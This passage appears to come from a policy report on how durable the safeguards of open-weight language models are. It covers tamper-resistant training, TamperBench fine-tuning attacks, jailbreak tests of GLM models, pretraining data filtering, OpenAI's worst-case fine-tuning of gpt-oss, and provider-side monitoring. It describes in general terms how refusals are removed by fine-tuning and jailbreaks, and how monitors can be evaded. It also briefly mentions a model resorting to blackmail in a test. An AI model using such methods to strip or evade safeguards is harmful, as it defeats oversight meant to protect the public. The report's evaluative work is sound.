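- L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss. A loss is a number that measures error, so lower is better. This one is low if the safeguard still works in the attacked copy.
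- E[…] means the average over a set of attacks that the developer chose in advance.
- L_retain is the loss on ordinary tasks. It is low if the model still handles harmless text well and its internal activity stays close to that of the model the developer started with.
- λ_TR and λ_retain (lambda) are positive numbers that set how much each goal counts.

The first loss applies to the model after an attack, and the second to the model as released. The two goals can conflict, and the lambdas set how much weight each one gets. In an example with invented numbers, one candidate set of weights has an ordinary loss of 1.0 and a tamper-resistance loss of 3.0. A second set is worse at ordinary tasks, with a loss of 1.3, but holds up much better under attack, with a loss of 1.2. If both lambdas are 1, the totals are 4.0 and 2.5, so training favours the second set. If the developer cares ten times as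 much about ordinary tasks and raises λ_retain to 10, the totals become 13.0 and 14.2, and training favours the first. The formula doesn't determine the right values for the lambdas, and a developer who competes for users on benchmark scores will be tempted to set λ_retain high.

### Why rehearsed attacks are a poor guide to real ones

The objective averages over attacks, but a real attacker picks the one that works best. Suppose an undefended model gets a harmfulness score of 0.85 after any of ten attacks, and a defence lowers the score to 0.10 for nine of them but has no effect on the tenth. The average falls to (9 × 0.10 + 0.85) / 10 = 0.175, which looks like a great success, but an attacker who uses the tenth attack still gets 0.85.

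Real attacks may also differ from those simulated in training. An attacker can change any combination of a model's billions of weights. TAR trains the model towards weights from which the simulated attacks, run for a limited number of steps, don't restore harmful behaviour. It doesn't guarantee resistance to an attack that runs longer, uses other data or takes a different form, such as interfering with the model's internal activity. Simulating more attacks helps, but it takes more compute and still leaves out the ones nobody has thought of.

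In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran evaluations of TAR and an earlier defence and found that small changes in the fine-tuning could determine whether a safeguard appeared to hold. In some cases, changing the random order of the training examples was enough. A defence that depends on such details may still slow down a careless attacker, but someone who can keep trying on their own computer will probably find a fine-tuning setup that defeats it.

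### How researchers measure durability

Researchers often measure durability as the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard survives. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. Papers that introduce a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. Casper and colleagues reviewed this literature and reported that the best methods survived only several hundred steps when people other than their inventors tested them. Pretraining, by comparison, takes hundreds of thousands of steps or more.

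Training steps are an awkward unit for comparing experiments. They differ in how many examples they cover and how far they move the weights, so 300 steps in one experiment can do more than 3,000 in another. Step counts also don't measure the skill or data an attacker needs. Still, the gap between results from a safeguard's inventors and those from outsiders is tenfold or more, which is too large for differences between steps to explain. It more likely reflects the inventors' choice of attacks, which tend to resemble the ones they trained against.

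TamperBench is an attempt to test all models and defences the same way. Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. Two used harmless data, to imitate accidents, six used harmful data, and one interfered with the model's internal activity. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering, one of them with TAR.

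For each pairing of a model and an attack, the researchers tried 40 versions of the attack and kept the most damaging. That makes 9 × 21 × 40 = 7,560 attempts if every pairing got all 40. Taking the best of 40 slightly overstates the attacks' strength, since some of the best results will have been lucky. But it is closer to real conditions than a single attempt, because attackers can experiment with downloaded weights as often as they like.

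They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a test that puts forbidden questions to a model and has another model grade the answers. In its rubric version, the score for an answer is

(1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two quality ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal therefore scores 0, and a detailed, persuasive answer scores close to 1. The formula contains no term for whether the answer is correct, so a damaged model that confidently writes nonsense can score well.

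Hossain and colleagues also tested the tampered models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its previous score. This rule excludes attacks that make a model refuse less but leave it too damaged to be much use to an attacker. For example, when the researchers maximized harmfulness without regard to exam score, one form of fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 59% to 18%.

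All 21 models failed: under the 90% rule, each could reach a harmfulness score above 0.74 with at least one kind of tampering. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Fine-tuning on harmful data generally did the most damage, while interfering with internal activity did comparatively little to models of that size. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised scores, to an average of 0.35 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

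Among the Llama models, the versions that Meta had trained as assistants were somewhat more harmful after tampering than the corresponding base models, even though Meta's safety training went into the assistants. Both refused at about the same rate after tampering, and the assistants seem to have scored higher on harmfulness because they wrote better answers. The Qwen3 family showed the opposite pattern, partly because its assistants kept more of their refusals, so the Llama result does not hold generally. But assistant training adds skill as well as refusals, and tampering can remove the refusals while leaving the skill.

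The largest gap in the evidence is that the main tests covered models of up to 8 billion parameters, while GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. Hossain and colleagues ran a few preliminary tests on larger models, which did not suggest that larger models are more resistant. Under the same kind of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.83. Stephen Casper, the lead author of the estimate of several hundred steps, also co-wrote TamperBench, so the two findings are not fully independent. However, Hossain and colleagues have published their code, so others can run the same test on any defence.

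### What resistance costs

A defence can also make a model worse at other tasks, and the hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct show how large this loss can be. CRL, one of the defences compared, trains a model to keep its internal activity for harmful content well separated from its activity for harmless content.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Exam score before any tampering | Highest harmfulness score after tampering |
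|---|---|---|
| Undefended | about 45% | 0.88 |
| CRL | about 45% | 0.87 |
| TAR | about 18% | 0.76 |

CRL kept the model's general ability but gave hardly any protection against malicious tampering. It helped somewhat against accidents, lowering the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. TAR reduced the worst case by 0.12 but lowered the model's exam score by 27 percentage points. About eight of those points came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Most exam questions have ten options, so guessing would score roughly 10%.

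The 90% rule is relative to each model's own starting score, so the tampered TAR model needed only about 16% on the exam to count. An attacker who gets a score of 0.76 from it has an assistant that answers most exam questions wrong. TAR made the model less useful to attackers partly by reducing its general usefulness. Tamirisa and colleagues had also reported some loss of general knowledge in their own tests.

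Hossain and colleagues also implemented seven defences themselves, including TAR and CRL, and applied each to three models. Two defences lowered the Llama models' exam scores to between 7 and 9%, no better than guessing, and harmfulness after tampering stayed at 0.70 or above. Four others left harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two models already trained as assistants. TAR had a minor effect on one model and none on the other two. The researchers had used the settings recommended by each defence's inventors, and better settings might have worked, so they searched for the best settings for TAR and a defence called Booster. The search made little difference against a full-strength attack, and harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or higher in every case.

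The tuned defences did much better against a deliberately weakened attack that was short and used mostly harmless data. Booster lowered the score for Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but on a Llama model it lowered the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Researchers designed many of these defences for roughly this situation, in which a customer slips some harmful examples into an otherwise normal fine-tuning job. A company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers can limit attackers to such weak attacks by screening data and capping the length of a job. The developer of an open-weight model can't impose these limits, so the results that look best in the literature often apply to a threat that open-weight developers don't face.

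These figures all concern refusals. Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. Casper and colleagues find that this safeguard survives tampering better when the filter removes a whole scientific field than when it targets a simple tendency such as toxicity.

### What official tests found in recent models

Government institutes have mostly tested how released models respond to prompts, without modifying the weights. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so any refusals came from the weights and not from Z.ai's filters.

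CAISI sent GLM-5.2 thirty requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them. The testers then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model still refused most requests under the most effective one. That jailbreak also tended to make the model's answers less detailed.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 on ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark in which the model is given a known flaw in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code and must produce a working exploit. GLM-5.2 worked as an agent with up to 300 turns per task and never refused. The tasks stated no malicious intent, and CAISI concludes that the safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with offensive work when malice isn't stated explicitly.

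This is hard for any developer to fix, because security professionals also build exploits, to prove that a flaw is serious. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai said it designed the safeguards of its next model, GLM-5.3, to distinguish harmful activity from bug fixing, teaching and authorised security testing. But anyone can type that they have authorisation. A hosted service can at least check a customer's identity, whereas a model on a private computer has only the text it receives. Its developer must therefore choose between refusing many defenders and helping attackers who describe their work neutrally.

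GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models in the comparison, but more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI tested the American models with their commercial filters switched on, so some of that gap reflects the filters rather than the quality of Z.ai's training. The comparison does match what users of each model would encounter. CAISI graded only willingness and detail, and did not check whether the answers were correct.

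The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had even less trouble with safeguards. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that they left its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro "largely unimpeded". V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but complied after a few repeat attempts. AISI was measuring skill, so its tasks presumably didn't announce criminal intent, and the low number of refusals is unsurprising after CAISI's ten exploit tasks. The results do show that neither developer had trained its model to avoid offensive cyber work as such.

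Prompt-based tests give a lower bound on misuse. Someone with the weights can use any prompt that CAISI or AISI used and can also tamper with the model, so they can do at least as much as someone limited to prompting. CAISI makes this point about its own results, and it did not test any model with the trained safeguards removed. A high refusal rate in such a test is reassuring about users who only send prompts, but it doesn't show how the model will behave after someone modifies it.

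In Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. According to Vonk, prompting alone succeeded in 64% of runs and altering the weights succeeded in 100%, with 50 runs for each variant. With that sample size, the margin of error on the 64% is about 13 percentage points either way, and 50 successes out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of 94%. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the safeguards would be weak at any plausible value.

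Fasano and colleagues add that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Two of the three techniques require a kind of access that Anthropic doesn't give its customers, so they failed because the weights are private. Only the prompting result compares the two models' protections under similar conditions, and there Claude also had Anthropic's system-level safeguards.

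Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It sells access to closed models, competes with the cheaper GLM-5.3, and ends its report by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Vonk, who generally argues for running models on one's own machine, thinks the concern can be both "genuine" and convenient. Any laboratory with enough hardware can check the claims about GLM-5.3 by downloading the model and repeating the tests. Outsiders can't examine Claude in the same way, so they have to take more of the claims about it on trust.

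## Missing knowledge and fine-tuning to supply it

To teach a model a dangerous subject it never learned, an attacker needs suitable data, expertise, computing power and some way to check the results. Developers can deliberately create this gap in the model's knowledge by filtering texts on the subject out of the pretraining data.

### What an attacker has to supply

Computing power is usually the cheapest item. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left texts on certain biological subjects out of language models' training data, then tried to teach the models those subjects. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. At an assumed rental price of four dollars per chip per hour, that costs 2 × 17 × 4 = 136 dollars. Larger models cost more to fine-tune. OpenAI assumed a seven-figure computing budget when it simulated an attack on gpt-oss, which is still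 a small fraction of the cost of building such a model from scratch.

Good data costs much more. O'Brien and colleagues used a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology, whose creators had spent more than $200,000 on the material and its test questions. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, because few people know enough to select it. It is less clear how much the quality of the data matters. O'Brien and colleagues say the relationship between the effort put into a dataset and the effect of training on it is poorly understood.

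An attacker who fine-tunes a model needs engineering skill and knowledge of the dangerous subject, and the engineering skill is becoming less necessary. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes Tinker, a service that handles the scheduling and chip management that used to make fine-tuning large models laborious. AI coding agents may do the same for people who train on their own machines. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that restoring filtered abilities has "historically taken time and skill", and AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) predicts that agents will get better at reproducing specialised biology models. Subject knowledge is harder to replace, since the attacker needs it to choose the training data and judge the model's answers.

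A model's answers are easy to check in some fields and very hard to check in others. An attacker can test malicious code by running it on their own computer. In biology, a wrong answer may look as convincing as a right one, and telling them apart can require a laboratory. To test whether its models could troubleshoot experiments, OpenAI had specialists with doctorates write questions about procedures they had carried out themselves, and asked twelve others to answer them for comparison. A novice who has trained a model on bad material has no such experts to consult and may never notice the mistakes.

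For biology, then, data and checking are the real bottlenecks. For hacking, checking is cheap and much of the relevant material is already public.

### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its training data

O'Brien and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, wanted to know whether a model that had never read about a subject would be hard to teach later. They built a filter with two stages:

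1. A program searches every document for words on a blocklist of technical terms. It passes any document with fewer than two of them, which lets through more than 90% of the collection at almost no cost.
2. A small language model, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, reads the remaining documents and decides which ones really concern the unwanted subjects. The filter discards those and keeps the rest.

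The second stage is meant to keep harmless texts from being removed just because they contain the listed words. It used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 chips.

The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The baseline was trained on unfiltered data. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist had flagged, about 8% of the main collection and 9% of the smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. A milder version applied the second stage to that final set, which kept nearly half of the flagged documents.

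### What the tests measured

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that subject experts wrote as a harmless proxy for dangerous biological knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while blind guessing should score 25%. The researchers had stopped training once their models could reach about 50%, only slightly better than always picking the longest answer.

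So they made two stricter versions of the test. The first dropped every question that three other models could answer without seeing the question. The second measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the list of options, so it could not compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the baseline but somewhat higher than models protected by circuit breaking, a kind of training applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text.

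Filtering seems to have left the models' ordinary abilities intact. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. But the models were small and had not been trained as assistants, so these tests might not reveal a loss that matters to a demanding user. The strict filter also removed a lot of harmless science, and the researchers accept that this could affect a model in ways standard tests miss.

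### How well the gap survives later training

When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing subjects, the models substantially resisted learning them through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The defences added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. Harmless fine-tuning also quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on the proxy test. This is what one would expect if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering prevents the model from learning it.

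O'Brien and colleagues expect the lasting obstacle to be the data rather than the 10,000 training steps. Anyone who can run 100 steps already has the equipment and skill to run thousands more, and 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the model's pretraining data.

Inventors' own tests tend to overstate how well a safeguard works, as they did for tamper-resistant training, so comparisons of filtering with later defences by other groups are important. Casper and colleagues rate filtering highly in their review, but this is weak corroboration because Casper and O'Brien led *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford (2026) provide better evidence in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medicine, again as a proxy, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and compared filtering with a leading form of unlearning, which is further training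 meant to erase a subject.

Filtering resisted fine-tuning better than unlearning did, by a margin that depended on the kind of filter. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents, restoring the largest model's grasp of medical text took 1.5 times as much fine-tuning data as it did after unlearning. When they removed only the medical words and phrases within documents, it took 13 times as much. *Deep Ignorance* reported a tenfold advantage from removing whole documents, so the size of the benefit evidently also varies with the competing defence and the way researchers measure recovery.

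Rathi and Radford also found that filtering works better in larger models. Their largest word-filtered model understood medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. These factors measure how little the model knows about medicine at release, not the compute an attacker would need to teach it, which is far less than 7,000 training runs. The word-filtered models were slightly worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine, and no worse at less related subjects.

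Developers might be able to widen the gap further. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting such text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning data to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone did. Stronger suppression somewhat reduces performance on material the developer wants to keep. Nobody has yet reported such results for a model of the size attackers would want.

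### When the missing data is public

Protein language models learn from sequences of the building blocks of proteins, much as a language model learns from text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data and found that the models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed nearly as good at predicting others. As in Rathi and Radford's work, the effect grew with model size.

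But fine-tuning on sequences from the removed virus families restored what the models had lost, and even for the largest model, with three billion parameters, the computing cost about $80. GovAI reports that other researchers also used fine-tuning to partly recover the missing ability in Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. It concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers when the data is public and the weights are open.

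The protein result doesn't transfer directly to chatbots. A protein model's missing data comes in a standard format, so an attacker hardly has to select or interpret anything, whereas a language model's missing knowledge is scattered across papers of very uneven quality. Still, AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) says developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for releasing weights. That is a poor argument for a specialised biology model trained on public sequences, because the effect of filtering can be undone for 80 dollars.

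### Information placed in front of the model

The main limit of filtering in *Deep Ignorance* is that a model can use information in the text it receives, without any fine-tuning, even if that information was absent from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one twice, once alone and once with the summary attached. The filtered models did well when the summary was attached. Any model connected to a search engine works in this open-book condition whenever it looks something up.

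Models with circuit breaking often failed to use the summary even though it contained the answer, so circuit breaking and filtering cover different weaknesses. None of the combinations withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology in place of accurate biology, and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

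How much the open-book weakness matters depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person with a search engine could have read the same page without the model's help, which is true for a single fact on a single page. But a capable model without specialist knowledge might still help a great deal with combining dozens of papers and explaining them to somebody who couldn't follow them alone.

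### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss and saw almost no effect on the model's biology performance. According to Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the company reused its GPT-4o filters for hazardous content and roughly halved the text from several biology collections. The researchers trained the refusals out of both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The two models performed about equally well on biology.

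The simplest explanation is that removing half of a large collection of documents still leaves enough to teach a model most of the same facts. As an invented example, suppose that a fact appears in 20 documents and that each gives the model a 20% chance of learning it. With all 20 documents, the chance of learning the fact is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 99%. With ten, it is still 89%. A filter that removes 19 of the 20 lowers it to 20%. *Deep Ignorance* aimed for removal and accepted the loss of harmless documents, so the two results can both be right.

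The comparison is also rough, since gpt-oss and o4-mini surely differ in other ways. Casper and colleagues take it as a sign that the results of filtering depend heavily on how a developer does it, and complain that model documentation seldom includes how much data a filter removed. The UK AI Security Institute makes the same complaint about Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, all of which have reported some filtering. Readers can learn very little from a release announcement that mentions filtering without these details.

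### Facts, habits and hacking

Filtering has worked best on factual knowledge from a whole field. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a scientific fact is precise, and a model can learn it only from the small share of documents that contain it. A model can learn habits such as rudeness, or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, from countless mild examples, and it needs no special knowledge to display them. When the team tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, the filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

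The same problem appears at a later stage of training, when models learn from example answers written by another model, the teacher. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found small groups of prompts for which having a different teacher write the answers removed an unwanted behaviour, such as resorting to blackmail in a contrived test, but deleting the prompts did not. The models must therefore have been able to learn the behaviour in other ways, and Engels and Nanda say they still can't identify the responsible examples.

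Filtering can also fail if the target is too narrow. Casper and colleagues cite work in which removing niche scientific topics gave no durable protection, perhaps because a model trained on the surrounding material can learn the missing topic from little additional data.

Hacking knowledge is hard to filter out for a different reason. Breaking into a program and repairing it both start with reading the code, understanding how it handles memory and input, and finding where it fails. A developer could remove texts on biological viruses and lose some virology, but removing everything that teaches a model to find bugs would ruin it as a programming assistant, which many customers want. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. Tse and colleagues add that researchers don't yet know which training content leads to which abilities, which makes filtering harder in general.

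OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss suggest that much of the skill involved in hacking is general. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on hacking exercises, which had little effect. Most of the failures they saw afterwards came from managing time badly, using tools poorly or giving up on promising approaches too early. If those are the obstacles, a model may get better at cyberattacks whenever its developer makes it a better agent, regardless of what the filter removed.

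### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues ran these experiments before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. OpenAI wanted to estimate the most harm an attacker could cause with the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, so its researchers acted as attackers.

The researchers imagined an adversary who had strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and that seven-figure budget, but who could not have built the model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without damaging its general ability. They then trained one version with web access to be as good as possible at biology, and another to be as good as possible at hacking.

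They compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and of OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" capability, its threshold for serious concern. In biology, a model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
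| Effect of the extra training | Large gains, mostly from lost refusals and web browsing | Slight gain, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests, worse on the others | Worse on all tests |
| Compared with open models | Generally the most capable, by small margins | Not compared |
| Hardest tasks | Below human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No success in simulated networks without hints |

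SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. The altered gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

Wallace and colleagues write that their findings "contributed to our decision to release the model". According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), that decision depended on whether attackers could fine-tune the model to High capability and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even with the company's best training methods. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss.

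This was a much more demanding test than counting refusals. The researchers did not fine-tune the competing open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated how much gpt-oss would add, which is a bias against OpenAI. Other weaknesses would tend to understate what gpt-oss would add. The specialist datasets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and the researchers did not try further pretraining on the documents that had been filtered out, which they say might have helped an attacker. Most of the tests also used harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks.

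The study could only estimate the worst case for gpt-oss as of August 2025, however carefully it was done. Attackers can still download the same weights, and the tools and data for modifying them keep improving.

### Newer models and comparable tests

Stronger open models have appeared since, including Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. The difference looks large in hacking: gpt-oss could not get through a simulated network unaided, while a year later, in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 matched the best American models at finding flaws. Public evidence on biology is thin. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes putting one harmless laboratory question to several models with access to scientific papers. A molecular biologist gave the best answers from Kimi K3 and V4-Pro 85%, compared with 75% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. With only one question and one examiner,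 this shows little more than that these models can handle specialist literature.

OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss therefore doesn't show that these models are safe. Each would need its own test, and few developers have published one. Thinking Machines, the American company that runs Tinker, has published one for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company says it fine-tuned versions that comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tasks beyond what existing open models offered. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release.

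The Inkling study is less informative than OpenAI's. It gives conclusions without scores, and it describes training away refusals but no attempt to teach the models dangerous skills. It also relies on the argument that equally strong or stronger models were already available to download, although Wallace and colleagues had cautioned against judging a release by its marginal risk alone. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose open models are more capable than gpt-oss, do not appear to have published comparable worst-case studies. Anthropic's altered copy of GLM-5.3 partly fills that gap, but Anthropic is a competitor and made the copy after the weights were public, too late for the result to affect the release.

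### Companies that sell fine-tuning

Several companies sell fine-tuning as a service to people who don't do it on their own computers. The customer uploads training examples, the company trains a copy of the model, and the customer sends requests to that copy on the company's servers. The company sees the data before training and the model before anyone uses it.

Microsoft's fine-tuning service automatically screens the uploaded data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. After training, it tests the new model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, and that an entire organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

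Such screening sometimes interferes with legitimate work. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complains that the company blocked a training file although its public moderation tool had flagged none of the examples. The rejection notice covers files that try to produce a model with forbidden outputs, as well as files that contain too many forbidden examples, so OpenAI may be judging the likely effect of the whole set. That is sensible, but an honest customer has to guess what to fix.

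*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) proposes a more thorough inspection to catch a harmful model before the customer can use it. An AI agent examines the training data, questions the model from before and after training, and compares how the two perform. No such inspection is completely reliable. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed that harmful training can get past a provider's checks. The provider can still monitor the finished model and close the account later.

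These controls don't affect someone who downloads the weights and trains them on their own hardware. No company sees the training data or the resulting model, and there is no account to suspend. Companies that only rent out chips normally don't inspect what their customers train either. A fine-tuning service that lets customers download the modified weights can't supervise the model after that.

Monitoring still has some value, because the people with the least technical skill have the most reason to use a convenient service. They must choose between that service, where the company may catch them, and a private route that takes more work. Coding agents that can set up a training run will make the private route easier, so monitoring will deter fewer people.

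Thinking Machines lets people fine-tune Inkling through Tinker or download it. Tinker customers are subject to the company's monitoring and terms of service, while people who download the model accept only its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). The company can close a Tinker account, but it can enforce the policy against a downloader only if it learns who that person is and what they did.

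## Running the model: who can see and stop misuse

Thinking Machines can't see what people do with a downloaded copy of Inkling, but another company might be able to, depending on where the model runs. An adversary can use an open model on their own machines, on chips rented from a cloud company, or through an inference provider that already runs it.

| | Own machines | Rented cloud computers | Inference provider |
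|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the user's identity | No outside party | Cloud company, as far as it checks | Provider, or a reseller in front of it |
| Who can read prompts and outputs | Only the user | Normally only the user | Provider, unless its system prevents that |
| Who knows the volume of use | Only the user | Cloud company, in chip-hours | Provider, in tokens |
| Who can cut off service | No outside party | Cloud company | Provider or reseller |

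Customers who rent chips install the software and load the weights themselves, so the cloud company normally sees neither prompts nor answers, though it does see the usage data it needs for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists hardware type, chip-hours, power draw and network traffic among the data cloud companies already record. These records can show that someone is running a large model around the clock, but a fraud operation and a customer-service department may produce much the same records. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) calls it uncertain whether unusual amounts of computation, for example from someone searching code for flaws, would stand out to cloud companies.

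An inference provider receives every prompt, but it may not know who wrote it. Many customers go through an aggregator, which offers one interface to many providers and forwards each request to one of them. OpenRouter, one such aggregator, advertises more than 600 models from more than 80 providers (Rašić, 2026, *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*). The provider may see only OpenRouter's account, and if the request came from an app, OpenRouter may see only the app's account. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, OpenRouter's usage policy bans purposes such as weapons of mass destruction and makes app operators responsible for their users' compliance. That is reasonable for honest operators but doesn't help when the operator is the adversary.

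### How provider-side monitoring works

Monitoring begins when a customer opens an account. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, and found that all four link requests to an authenticated account. Linking requests to an account falls short of the identity checks that banks must carry out. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

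Once a customer is sending requests, classifiers can block an exchange immediately or flag it for review by a person or another model. Reviewing every flagged exchange takes a lot of work because harmful requests are rare, so false alarms can far outnumber correct flags. In a made-up example, one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, it flags 95 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the flagged requests are harmless. Reviewers can reduce the work by starting with accounts that trigger the classifier repeatedly.

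Providers need records to see a pattern of misuse. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for certain models, according to Ansari. OpenAI also lets some customers opt out of content storage. An adversary who spreads the work over several months or many accounts is harder to recognise.

If reviewers confirm the misuse, the provider can warn the customer, limit their rate of requests, close their account or report them to the authorities. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, but for most other misuse the provider largely decides whether to report it.

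A ban from a closed model's developer is an obstacle to misuse, although the customer may return under another name. With an open model, a banned customer can also take the same prompts to another company that hosts the same weights. One careful host therefore does more for its own reputation than for public safety, unless most other hosts are careful too.

Ansari classifies 20 ways of governing models while they run and finds that 15 use technology already in commercial use. But those 15 are ready only where the provider cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. None of the 20 is adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

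### How often hosts of open models monitor use

Nobody seems to have published a count. Ansari's evidence covers what four very large vendors offer, but not how often they review or ban anyone. No comparable survey covers the dozens of smaller companies that serve models through OpenRouter.

Scattered evidence suggests that open models get less scrutiny than closed ones. The cloud company DigitalOcean says it doesn't store prompts sent to Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models on its AI platform, whereas prompts sent to OpenAI's models on the same platform are subject to OpenAI's retention policy. A host that stores nothing can still run a classifier on each request as it comes in, but it can't later check what else the customer asked.

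AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro were largely unhindered, and it didn't run them on the developers' own services. AISI doesn't say whether it used a commercial host or its own machines, so the tests don't show whether outside hosts stop misuse. Hosts have a commercial reason to do little to prevent it. They sell the same models and compete mostly on price and speed, and monitoring adds cost and drives away some honest customers.

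### The case against inspecting customers' work

Hospitals, law firms and companies with trade secrets have good reasons to keep their prompts private, and NTIA lists this confidentiality among the benefits of open weights. Provider-side monitoring reduces that benefit, and most people whose text a reviewer reads have done nothing wrong.

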